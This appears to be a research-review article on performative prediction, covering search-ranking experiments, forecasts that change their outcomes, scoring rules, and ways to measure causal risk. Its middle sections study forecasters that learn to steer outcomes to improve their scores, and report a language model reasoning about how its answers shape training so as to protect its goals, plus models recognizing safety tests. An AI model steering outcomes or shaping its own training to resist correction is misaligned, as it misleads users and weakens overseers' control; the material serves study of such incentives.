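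Google's first result received 43% of clicks in its normal place and 24% when it swapped places with the second, a 44% drop even though the result itself had not changed. Swapping it with the third result reduced its share to about 16%. In searches where Google normally shows a shopping box, moving the first result from first place without ads or boxes to second place below them reduced its clicks by 66%.

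In every order that Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested, the top result got the most clicks on average. A search engine that ranked results by their clicks would tend to keep whichever of these orders it started with, so all of them are close to performatively stable. But they are not equally good, since Google's first choice got more clicks in the top position than its second or third choice did when the extension put them there. A match between a ranking and the clicks it receives is therefore weak evidence that the ranking is the best one.

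The researchers contacted the participants personally, so the participants may not be typical of search users. But the European Commission had reported a similar effect for a two-place drop in Britain, in the case that led it to fine Google's parent company in 2017 for favoring Google's shopping service. The experiment also measured only the immediate response to a new order, and nobody retrained a search engine on the resulting clicks.

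Mendler-Dünner and colleagues measured performative power, the largest average change in people's outcomes that a platform could cause by changing its algorithm. *Performative Power* (2022) had applied this measure to an earlier observational study of search advertising. Moving an ad from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per viewing, a 21% increase. The absolute increase is far smaller than the effect on ordinary search results because few people click on any given ad.

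The effect on a whole business depends on how much of its traffic comes from the search engine. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) gives the example of a site that gets 80% of its search visitors from Google, with 70% of those visitors coming when the site ranks in the top two results. In the experiment, the first result lost 44% of its clicks when it moved down one place, and the second lost 39%. By these figures, if Google always showed the site one place lower in those searches, the site would lose at least 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.39, or about 22%, of its search visitors.

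### Forecasts that people react to later

In a time series, people can respond to a forecast only after they hear it, and their response may take weeks to affect the outcome. *Performative Time-Series Forecasting* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) therefore lets the distribution depend on time as well as on the model, as D(θ, t). Its main example is a forecast of COVID-19 deaths. A high forecast can lead to restrictions, which reduce people's movements and, later, deaths. A low forecast can have the opposite effect.

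Their method first finds the delay at which a related series, such as mobility, most closely matches the outcome being forecast. It then predicts the related series that far ahead and uses that prediction to forecast the outcome. They tested it with five neural architectures on weekly COVID-19 deaths up to eight weeks ahead and on Los Angeles traffic up to two hours ahead. Compared with ordinary training of the same architectures, it reduced average error by 37.1% for deaths and 12.8% for traffic. When they retrained the models regularly as new data arrived, the reductions were 16.3% for deaths and 18.9% for traffic.

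These gains in forecasting are useful, but they are not evidence about performative risk, because Zhao and colleagues tested every model on the same recorded outcomes, which none of the models' forecasts had influenced. The method also predicts mobility from past mobility alone, without using published forecasts. It may do better simply because it anticipates changes in a related series, whatever caused them. To estimate performative risk, researchers would need to know how deaths or traffic would have changed if people had received a different forecast.

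### Shifts that are only partly the model's doing

Banks also fail because of recessions, and traffic changes with the weather. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, describe such cases with a mixture:

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t) D(θ) + α_t P_t

P_t is a distribution that changes over time for reasons unrelated to the predictor, and α_t, between 0 and 1, is the share of the data at time t that comes from P_t. Setting α_t = 0 gives the original theory.

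An outside influence can make retraining more reliable. The condition for success becomes

ε < γ / ((1 − α_min) β)

where α_min is the smallest value of α_t. If outside forces always account for at least half the data, retraining can cope with a response twice as strong as before. However, the stable predictor now moves, so retraining can only follow it. Lee and Zrnic prove that the total excess loss, compared with using the stable predictor at every step, is at most proportional to the initial distance from that predictor plus the total distance that it moves.

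Suppose half the small banks respond to the agency's forecast as before and the other half fail at a rate that depends only on the economy. If that rate is 20%, the stable forecast for all the banks is 25%. If a lasting recession then raises the rate to 40%, the stable forecast becomes 37.5%. Yearly retraining catches up quickly, moving the forecast from 25% to 35%, 37% and then 37.4%. But if the economy alternated between the two rates every year, the forecast would always be a year behind. The agency would eventually forecast 27% in the years when 35% of the banks fail and 35% in the years when 27% fail.

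Lee and Zrnic also analyse methods that search for the optimal predictor by deploying slightly different versions of a predictor and observing how the data change. If the optimal predictor moves little, the average excess loss per step shrinks over time. This guarantee requires the performative risk to be convex, meaning that its graph curves upward everywhere, so small improvements lead to the overall minimum. A strong response to the forecast can make the risk non-convex. For example, if the banks' failure probability were 0.2 + 0.6θ, retraining would still converge, but the graph would curve downward. If half the banks ignored the forecast, it would curve upward again.

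## Would a forecaster rewarded for accuracy steer the outcome?

The agency that forecast small-bank failures would have minimized its expected loss by falsely predicting none, because that forecast made the outcome easier to predict. For a trained forecaster to do the same, the score has to reward steering the outcome, the training method has to pass that reward on to the model, and the trained model has to act on it.

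The question has become practical because AI forecasts are now good enough for people to rely on. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters from the forecasting site Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025 they had led by 20 points. Four of the professionals still ranked above every individual AI system. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result against people with exceptional forecasting records. AI forecasts also reach readers through publications such as Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), which presents AI systems' probabilities and reasoning alongside those of human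 experts.

### Why the score rewards steering

A scoring rule assigns a number to a stated probability and an outcome, where higher is better. The rule is strictly proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the probability it believes. Negative squared error is strictly proper, and so is the logarithmic score, which developers use to train language models to predict text. The guarantee that honest forecasts score best assumes that the forecast cannot affect the event. Most authors leave this assumption unstated, but *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated it in 1956.

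Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study forecasts that can change the probability of the event they predict. Let θ be the published probability and f(θ) the probability that the event then has. They call a forecast honest if f(θ) = θ, which is the same condition as performative stability. They prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases in which only one forecast is honest and a different forecast has a higher expected score. If f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth responses, the best-scoring forecast has zero probability of being honest, unless it lies at an extreme such as 0 or 100%.

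The reason is visible in a formula. For a yes-or-no event, the expected score under any smooth proper rule has the form

S = G(θ) + G′(θ) · (f(θ) − θ)

where G is a convex function. The slope of S is

G″(θ) · (f(θ) − θ) + G′(θ) · f′(θ)

The first term is zero at an honest forecast. The second is zero only if a small change in the forecast has no influence on the outcome, or if G is at its lowest point, which for squared error is a forecast of 50%. In every other case, a small shift in the right direction improves the score. With squared error, a misstatement of size e lowers the score by an amount proportional to e², while the more predictable outcome raises it by an amount proportional to e, which is larger when e is small enough.

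Sometimes several forecasts are honest. In an example by Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether depositors will rush to withdraw their money from a bank, and readers respond so that

f(θ) = θ − 1.5 (θ − 0.1)(θ − 0.6)(θ − 0.9)

The expected squared errors work out as follows:

| Published forecast | Probability of a run | Honest? | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | No | 0.081 |
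| 10% | 10% | Yes | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | Yes | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | Yes | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | No | 0.054 |

The honest forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same expected loss, although 10% leaves the bank fairly safe and 90% nearly ruins it. The best-scoring forecast is 100%, which is false and makes a run more likely than any other forecast would.

The best-scoring forecast can be further from the truth when people respond more strongly to it. Let L be the most that the true probability can change per unit of change in the forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues derive a general bound for squared error, which implies that the best-scoring forecast θ of a yes-or-no event misses the true probability by at most L · |θ − ½|. If L is 0.1, the miss cannot exceed five percentage points. For the small banks, L was 0.4 and the best-scoring forecast was 0, so the limit was 20 points, and the forecast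 missed by exactly that much.

Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random linear responses with five possible outcomes. The best-scoring forecast was 0.10 away from the true probabilities on average, about the same distance as moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. Nobody knows whether real audiences respond like these random functions, so the simulations show only that large errors don't require a contrived response.

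If L is known, the right proper scoring rule can keep the best-scoring forecast of a yes-or-no event as close to honest as we like. But the stakes under such a rule must vary exponentially. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two-thirds and a few cents near one half. A model trained this way might be much worse at forecasting events near 50%. With three or more outcomes, they prove that no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) gives a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation in a model of yes-or-no forecasts with audits.

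### When training passes the reward on

Ordinary training need not produce the best-scoring forecast. Training on recorded outcomes treats them as fixed, so the second term of the slope, which contains the forecast's influence, drops out. The first term moves the forecast toward the true probability and becomes zero once the forecast gets there. Oesterheld and colleagues show that repeated retraining therefore leads to honest forecasts under suitable conditions. In the bank-run example, retraining settles at 10% if it starts below 60% and at 90% if it starts above 60%. No starting point below 100% leads to the best-scoring forecast.

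Training that ignores a forecast's influence on the outcome can still cause unintended harm. Tsoy and colleagues found that when a forecast makes an event less likely, a single forecast fitted to the old data can be further from the truth, and change the outcome more, than the forecast with the lowest performative risk.

A model learns to steer only if it is rewarded for the later effects of its forecasts. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe performative prediction as a special case of reinforcement learning in which each action is deploying a model. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed how such a reward can enter training unnoticed. Their example is a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better or by changing its users so that their clicks are easier to predict.

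The model has an incentive to change the users if its output affects later data, but not if the data are fixed and independent of the model. This incentive may stay hidden, meaning the model would not learn to act on it even with unlimited capacity and training. Krueger and colleagues tested whether changing the training method could reveal a hidden incentive while the score stayed the same.

In the simplest test, a model predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them removes all the randomness from the other in the next round. This adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now but reduces the error later. Models trained by ordinary gradient descent predicted values near zero, as intended.

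Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many models side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly adjusts their training settings. With large populations, the models often learned to sacrifice accuracy on one number to make the other predictable. Each model still learned only from its current error, but the outer loop kept the models whose earlier predictions had made their current task easier.

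A company that repeatedly keeps whichever forecaster did best in live use makes the same kind of selection by hand. This could reward steering if each forecaster's output affects the outcomes the company later uses to score it.

The second test is a game that an agent plays against its own previous move:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

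Cooperating always lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next round's reward by a full point. An agent trained only for its immediate reward should defect. Population-based training again often produced cooperation, especially with large populations and frequent selection.

Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, sometimes failed this test even without an outer loop. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating in about 80–90% of rounds. If both rows of the table were equally common, defecting would earn an average of 0 and cooperating −0.5. But an agent tends to repeat its moves, so it mostly records −0.5 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. This is confounding, because the agent's habits affect both its previous move and its present one, and its value estimates reflect the resulting association between cooperating and higher reward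 rather than the effect of cooperating.

In a simulated news recommender, population-based training made the system accurate sooner than ordinary training did, and also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. The extra change appeared only in models that were more than 60% accurate. Less accurate models changed their users less than the ordinarily trained models did. Krueger and colleagues built the users' responses into the simulation, so the result is evidence about training methods, not about real readers.

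They also tried to fix this by repeatedly moving the models between copies of the environment, so that any benefit from steering went to whichever model came next. This nearly eliminated the problem in both small tests, though agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time when populations were small and selection was very frequent. It did not work in the recommender.

### What current models do

The closest recent evidence comes from Apollo Research, an AI safety lab. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) noticed that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons about how its answers might shape later models, even though nobody had prompted it to and the tasks did not mention training. In some cases it decided what to do partly by reasoning that a bad action could be reinforced and become more likely in future. It appeared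 to assume that the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman warn that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to keep training from changing them.

GLM-5.3 reasoned about how its answers would affect training, which is still far from steering an outcome through a forecast. To do that, a model would have to recognize that people will react to its forecast, work out how their reaction would change the event, and publish a less honest number because that number would score better. In both cases, the model considers consequences of its output beyond the immediate task.

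Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit grew out of reasoning about tests and rewards during reinforcement learning. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a joint post by Apollo and OpenAI, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report elaborate reasoning of this kind in a model under development. A model that reasons about how it will be scored might work out that steering the outcome would improve its score, even if its training had never rewarded steering. It could also be wrong about what earns the reward. Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe how a model can correctly recognize a safety test and still conclude that it must follow dangerous instructions to pass.

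### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed removing the reward for influence altogether. An oracle, in this literature, is an AI that only answers questions. Their counterfactual oracle occasionally has its answer hidden from everyone at random. An automatic system then waits for the outcome and scores the answer. If people do see the answer, the oracle gets no score. With E equal to 1 when the answer is hidden and 0 otherwise, the reward is

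R = E · S(outcome, answer)

The oracle is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer, so its best strategy is to predict what would happen if nobody read it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same point with a causal diagram in which no path leads from the world where people read the answer to the oracle's reward.

The drawback is that the published forecasts can be wrong. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 when the network's published forecast was 6. The only forecast that would have come true was 10.5. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones.

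Whether this matters depends on how the forecast is used. A warning should tell us what would happen if nobody reacted. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that predictions of future risks should ideally prompt action that stops them from coming true. The same forecast would mislead an investor who is affected by how everyone else reacts.

The oracle also learns only from the hidden answers. If one answer in a hundred is hidden, the other 99 provide no feedback. The questions must have outcomes that an automatic system can check, and scoring some forecasts requires costly action, such as giving a medical treatment without having seen the forecast about it. The users also can't ask a second oracle the hidden question, because the first might then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. The design in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* hides answers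 only inside the model that the system uses for planning, so no real answers have to be hidden. Its answers then depend on how well that model represents a world without them.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's alternative is to let people read every answer but restrict the oracle to a short list of safe ones. This limits the effects an answer can have, but the oracle can still be rewarded for giving a self-fulfilling answer.

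### Setting forecasters against each other

Many forecasts affect events because people use them to choose actions. Suppose a firm will fund whichever of two projects the forecaster says is more likely to succeed. Project A has a 60% chance of success and project B has a 5% chance. If the forecaster reports both honestly, the firm funds A and the forecaster's expected squared error is 0.24. If it reports 0% for A instead, the firm funds B, which will very probably fail, and the expected error drops to about 0.05. Nobody discovers that the forecast for A was false, because the firm never tries A.

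Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proves that competition can remove this incentive. The firm asks two forecasters and pays each the difference between its own score and its rival's. If both forecast B honestly, their scores are equal when the firm picks B, so neither gains by getting B chosen. The firm can also penalize lying, for example by acting on the more optimistic of the two forecasts for each project. If one forecaster reports 0% for A and its honest rival reports 60%, the firm funds A, and the dishonest forecaster expects to lose by 0.36. Hudson also proves that only zero-sum scoring, in which one forecaster's gain is the other's loss, can remove the incentive.

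In toy experiments, models trained with the zero-sum score did not learn to steer, even where an ordinary score would have rewarded steering. Zero-sum training also removed steering from models that had already learned it, faster and more completely than removing the reward for steering did.

The method asks for forecasts of what would happen under each action, as van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend predicting a patient's outcome under each treatment. It therefore fits cases where a forecast affects the outcome only through a decision that somebody can specify in advance. It would not stop depositors from reacting to a published forecast of a bank run. The argument is also weaker if the forecasters have different information. A forecaster with more information than its rival about project B can expect to win when the firm picks B, which gives it a reason to steer the firm towards B.

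## How can causal risk be measured?

Ordinary records seldom contain interventions, so to measure the causal risk G, an analyst has to run an experiment, find a natural experiment, or rely on assumptions instead.

### Randomizing the action or the prediction

The most direct method is to set the action at random and score the forecaster on what happens next. If the random values follow the variable's usual distribution, the average squared error is an unbiased estimate of G, even when there are hidden common causes.

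Measuring the effect itself often takes less data than comparing risks. In the advertising example, the true slope is 1, but the slope estimated from the records is 1.5. With randomized advertising, about 30 periods would give the firm an 80% chance of ruling out a slope of 1.5. Showing that a forecaster with slope 1 has a lower squared error than one with slope 1.5 would take about 140 periods. The comparison needs more data because it depends on whether the true slope is below the midpoint, 1.25, and 1 is only half as far from 1.25 as from 1.5.

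Another kind of experiment randomizes whether people see the prediction. It measures the effect of using the forecaster, including everything people do in response. Such an experiment could show whether the sepsis model's AUC was low because doctors were preventing the cases it predicted. If they were, the AUC would be higher among patients whose predictions stayed hidden. The experiment can be small if the effect is large. The clinic's heart model cut the share of patients with heart attacks from 25% to 12.5%, and an experiment with 150 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of that size.

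However, a doctor who sees predictions for some patients may start to treat the others differently. Randomizing whole institutions avoids this but leaves far fewer independent units. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) describes a US government trial of early warning systems, which predict which pupils will drop out. The trial covered about 38,000 pupils in 73 schools, about half of which adopted a system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence, but the trial found no effect on suspensions or low grade averages. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites the same trial as evidence that the systems also reduce course failures. If pupils at the same school resemble each other even slightly (an intraclass correlation of 0.05), the trial was only as informative as one that randomized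 about 1,400 pupils individually.

Online services can randomize individual users, but the changes they test often have tiny effects. Detecting an effect of δ standard deviations takes about 16/δ² users per group, or about 1.8 million when δ is 0.003. *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025) adds that such experiments run for weeks and may give some users worse service.

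### Randomizing a small share of decisions

A firm can also keep its usual rule and add some chance to it, provided that it records how likely each action was. Inverse-probability weighting then estimates the causal risk from all the records:

Ĝ = (1/n) Σ_i [q(x_i) / e(x_i)] · (y_i − f_i)²

Here x_i is the action in case i, y_i is the outcome and f_i is the forecast. e(x_i) is the probability with which the firm chose that action in those circumstances, and q(x_i) is the action's probability under the intervention.

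Suppose the shop had drawn its prices by lottery, with a 75% chance of the high price in holiday weeks and a 6.25% chance in ordinary weeks. On average, this would produce the same records as before. For G, the high price has a 20% chance every week. The table scores the forecaster that guesses the recorded averages, 155 or 106:

| Recorded weeks | Share of records | Chance of that price | Weight | Squared error |
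|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, high price | 5% | 6.25% | 3.2 | 5,625 |
| Holiday, high price | 15% | 75% | 0.27 | 625 |
| Ordinary, low price | 75% | 93.75% | 0.85 | 39 |
| Holiday, low price | 5% | 25% | 3.2 | 8,789 |

The unweighted average of the errors is 844, which is S. The weighted average is 2,356, which is G.

The drawback is lower precision. Suppose the loss has a standard deviation of 1. If all 10,000 decisions are random, the estimate has a standard error of 1/√10,000 = 0.01. If only 2% are random, the firm has 200 random records, and the standard error is 1/√200, or about 0.07.

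Weighting all 10,000 records gives a somewhat more precise estimate. If there are two possible prices, the firm follows its usual rule in 9,900 records and does the opposite in 100. An intervention that sets the price by coin toss gives each group half the weight in the average. The 9,900 records determine their half almost exactly, but the other half depends on only 100 records, so the standard error is 0.5/√100 = 0.05.

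Randomizing only a small share of decisions mainly spreads the experiment over a longer period. To reach a standard error of 0.01 from the random records alone, the firm would still need 10,000 random decisions, which would take 500,000 records in total.

### Adjusting ordinary records

Without randomization, the analyst has to estimate the probabilities e from the records. Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2023), in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, explain that this requires overlap and no hidden common causes, as back-door adjustment does. They also assume that patients who received a treatment had the same outcome they would have had if an intervention had assigned it to them. This assumption can fail if the records combine different versions of the treatment.

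The model under evaluation doesn't have to be correct, and it can use fewer variables than the adjustment does.

Suppose a model correctly predicts that 40% of a group of patients would have a heart attack without treatment. Half of them are smokers with a 60% risk, and the others have a 20% risk. Doctors treat 80% of the smokers and 20% of the others. Only a fifth of the untreated patients are smokers, so only 28% of the untreated have a heart attack, and the model seems to overestimate the risk. Weighting each untreated smoker by 1/0.2 = 5 and each untreated nonsmoker by 1/0.8 = 1.25 restores the original proportions and gives 40%. Including the treated patients without any correction would not help. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019) points out that ordinary evaluation penalizes a valid model of untreated risk because its predictions don't match the outcomes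 of patients who respond to treatment.

The weights are only as good as the analyst's estimate of how doctors choose. A doubly robust estimator therefore adds a second model, h, which predicts the loss from the patient's characteristics:

Ĝ = (1/n) Σ_i [h_i + (1{A_i = a} / e_i) · (loss_i − h_i)]

The term 1{A_i = a} is 1 if the patient received the treatment under evaluation (here, no treatment) and 0 otherwise. Boyer and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the estimate is correct if either e or h is correct. The same formula can estimate the share of heart attacks. If h is wrongly set to 28% for everyone but e is correct, the weighted corrections average 12 percentage points, which brings the estimate to 40%. If e is wrongly set to 0.5 for everyone but h is correct, the corrections average zero and the estimate is again 40%.

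Now suppose the records don't show who smokes. The analyst will estimate h as 28% and e as 0.5 for everyone. Both are wrong, and the doubly robust estimate is 28%. Because the hidden confounder biases the score used to compare models, an analyst who trusted that score would reject the correct model for one that predicts 28%.

*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) instead assumes a limit on how much hidden confounders could matter, and calculates a range for the score. For example, banks observe defaults only among people who took out loans. Suppose 60% of the applicants with a certain profile received loans and 10% of them defaulted. If the remaining 40% would have defaulted at a rate between 10% and 30%, the rate for all applicants is between 10% and 18%. The expected squared error is then between 0.090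 and 0.154 for a forecast of 10%, and between 0.094 and 0.148 for a forecast of 16%. The higher forecast is better if the applicants without loans would have defaulted more than 17.5% of the time.

The analyst can then judge whether such a rate is plausible. Rambachan and colleagues did something similar with data from a large Australian bank, where a credit score seemed more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. They calculated the "breakdown" level of hidden confounding at which this difference would disappear.

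Treatments that can start at any time need weights that change over time. Keogh and van Geloven (2023), in *Prediction under interventions*, evaluated predictions of what would happen to patients who never received a liver transplant. They cut off each patient's record at any transplant and weighted the remaining patients by the inverse of their chance of having gone without a transplant so far. If a stable patient has a 90% chance of going without a transplant in each quarter, the weight after a year is 1/0.9⁴, or about 1.5. For a sicker patient with a 50% chance, the weight is 16, so a few very sick patients can dominate the score.

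In Keogh and van Geloven's simulations, their method recovered the true performance of a correct model. Scoring only the patients who happened to stay untreated made the same model look no better than predicting the average risk for everyone. When they violated the method's assumptions, it was also biased, but less than the simpler method in 58 of 64 comparisons.

They then applied it to records of 43,190 people on the US liver waiting list. The average predicted three-year risk of dying or becoming too ill for the list was 54.1% without a transplant and 11.7% with one. They used the c-index to measure how well the models ranked patients. This is the probability that, of two patients, the one who died or became too ill first had the higher predicted risk. The c-index was 0.749 for predictions without a transplant but only 0.561 for predictions with one, where 0.5 is chance. A surgeon who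 allocated organs by the difference between the two predictions would therefore be relying partly on a poor ranking. These scores are correct only if the records contain everything that influenced both who received an organ and how patients fared.

### Natural experiments

A rule with a cutoff can create a natural experiment, because cases just above and just below the cutoff are nearly alike but treated differently. Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System estimated each pupil's probability of graduating on time and assigned a label of low, moderate or high risk. Pupils were labeled high risk if their estimated probability plus a margin of about 0.03 fell below 0.785. Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design to estimate the effect of the labels on graduation. They fitted a line to the graduation rates on each side of the cutoff, using pupils within 0.01 of it, and measured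 the gap between the two lines at the cutoff.

The system predicted well. For about 215,000 eighth-grade pupils, the score had an AUC of 0.80. Nearly 97% of low-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk and fewer than 70% of high-risk pupils. The estimated effects of the labels were much less certain:

| Change of label | Effect on graduation rate | 95% confidence interval | Pupils near the cutoff |
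|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate | +2.2 points | −2.7 to 7.1 | 2,746 |
| Moderate to high | +4.8 points | −2.0 to 11.6 | 1,888 |

These results are compatible with no effect, but also with the high-risk label raising scores by 11 points, which would be a large gain. Detecting a true effect of 4.8 points with 80% probability would take about four times as many pupils near the cutoffs. The estimates apply only to those pupils.

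The main advantage of a regression discontinuity over adjustment is that it requires no list of confounders. In Wisconsin, however, it measured the effect of a label, not of the tutoring or counseling that might follow. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that nobody systematically recorded what schools did in response to the scores, so we cannot tell whether the help was ineffective or whether many pupils never received any.

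Perdomo and colleagues argue that individual scores were unnecessary for directing help. Characteristics of schools and districts identified pupils at risk almost as well, and five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. Their argument assumes that help works equally well for every pupil who isn't already very likely to graduate. This assumption is hard to check without records of the help.

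### Simulators and physical rigs

If a simulator also gives two matched runs the same random noise, the difference between their outcomes is the exact effect of the action in that particular case. *Composable Causality* (Ferdous and Gani, 2026) provides a toolkit that stores the noise from the first run and reuses it in the second. If the noise were instead drawn independently for each run, with a standard deviation of 10, an analyst would need 20,000 pairs of runs to estimate the average effect with a standard error of 0.1.

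Separate noise also makes forecasters harder to compare. Most of the DoTime suites use it. In the suite of eight causal structures, Thumm and colleagues found that the methods they tested had squared errors between 0.75 and 1.52 times the outcome's variance. They concluded that squared error could not rank the methods' causal quality, because most of the error came from noise that no method could predict. They therefore relied on how often each method predicted the right direction.

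A forecaster's score in a simulator applies to the real system only if the simulator reproduces the relevant mechanisms, including any hidden common causes. Failing such a test is therefore more informative than passing it. Chronos-2 missed the effect of heating in simulated houses even though its inputs included future weather, and a real house is unlikely to be easier. Amria and colleagues accordingly describe response gain as a test of a necessary condition for control. A forecaster that passes could still fail in a house where the occupants open a window whenever the heating is high.

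Physical rigs have real mechanisms, but nobody can replay their noise, and results from one system may not carry over to another. In the wind tunnel, the kind of model that Thumm and colleagues tested clearly beat repeating the last value. When the same kind of model predicted patients' blood levels of the drug warfarin, it did only 0.5% better than that baseline, well within the variation between training runs.

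Without a simulator or interventions, an analyst can still compare two models' forecasts, but their disagreement gives only a lower bound on the worse model's error.

### Offline scores and live experiments

Companies that run online services usually test changes offline first and try only the most promising ones on real users. Comparing the results of the two stages shows how well an offline score predicts a change's effect on users.

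Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, tested whether a classifier trained on past conversations could predict the effect of changing an AI assistant at Meta. The classifier predicted whether a user would return within six hours. They applied it to each candidate version's responses in 4,832 fixed test cases and compared the change in score with the change in engagement in a seven-day live experiment.

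The classifier's good record on past live experiments did not guarantee that the score would work for new kinds of change. On 286 comparisons from earlier experiments, the classifier predicted a significant change in the wrong direction only eight times. In the next five experiments, it predicted 32 significant changes and was right about none. Twenty-two had the wrong sign, all in comparisons between models of different capability tiers. In the eight experiments after that, 31 of its 72 predictions had the wrong sign.

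Li and colleagues also tested a formula that combined the classifier's score with three other features, including whether the candidate came from a higher or lower tier. They fitted it to earlier live experiments and finalized it before the later ones began. In the last eight experiments, 58 of its 75 predictions were right and none had the wrong sign. For the other 17, the live experiment found no significant change. The formula's improvement over the classifier came mostly from comparisons between tiers. Between models of the same tier, its advantage was too small to establish.

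The formula is good evidence that past experiments can correct an offline score, but the company had to run those experiments first. Every prediction was made before its experiment, but Li and colleagues chose how to analyse the results after they knew the outcomes. They also warn that engagement is not the same as benefit, since a user may return because the first answer didn't help.

Offline scores tend to be more reliable for outcomes that follow directly from the decision. *Deep-learning Causal Retrieval Optimization for Efficient e-commerce Distribution in Pinterest* (2026) tested rules for when to retrieve shopping results. Replaying old records predicted almost exactly how often a new rule would retrieve them. It also reliably predicted whether clicks would rise or fall, but it gave only a rough trend for what users did over a whole session.

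A recommender with a better offline score can also do better on one live outcome and worse on another. Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, randomly divided users of the online shop OTTO among five versions of a recommender, which together made 26.5 million recommendations. The offline score was recall, the share of held-out clicks that went to one of the recommender's top 20 products. A 1% increase in recall was associated with 0.9% more clicks per recommendation but 0.2% fewer purchases per click, though total sales still rose. All five versions were the same model with different settings, so the experiment doesn't show that recall would correctly rank different models.

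### The least test for each kind of system

How much testing a system needs depends on how its predictions can affect the outcome:

| Deployed system | Least test that would reveal its gap | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for a decision that cannot affect the outcome, such as taking an umbrella | Ordinary error on recent data, since there is no causal gap to find | Later changes in conditions |
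| What-if tool for prices or advertising | Randomize a small share of decisions and compare the real effect with the predicted one | Slow effects, and plans outside the tested range |
| Economic model for choosing a policy rule | Check whether its coefficients stayed the same when policy changed before | Kinds of policy that nobody has tried |
| Forecaster inside a controller | Measure response gain in matched simulated runs, then make small random changes to the real controls | Errors in the unusual plans that a controller seeks out |
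| Agent trained on experts' records | Let it act in a simulator or under supervision, and score the results | Situations that the trial leaves out |
| Risk model that guides treatment | Hide its predictions for randomly chosen patients or clinics | Effects of later retraining |
| Risk labels with a fixed cutoff | Compare people just above and just below the cutoff | Effects on everyone else |
| Recommender or AI assistant | Randomize users between the old and new versions | Slow changes in users' habits |
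| Published forecast | Add small random changes to the published number | Reactions to large changes |
| Simulated survey respondents | Ask about traits that the treatment should not change | Wrong responses from respondents whose traits stay the same |
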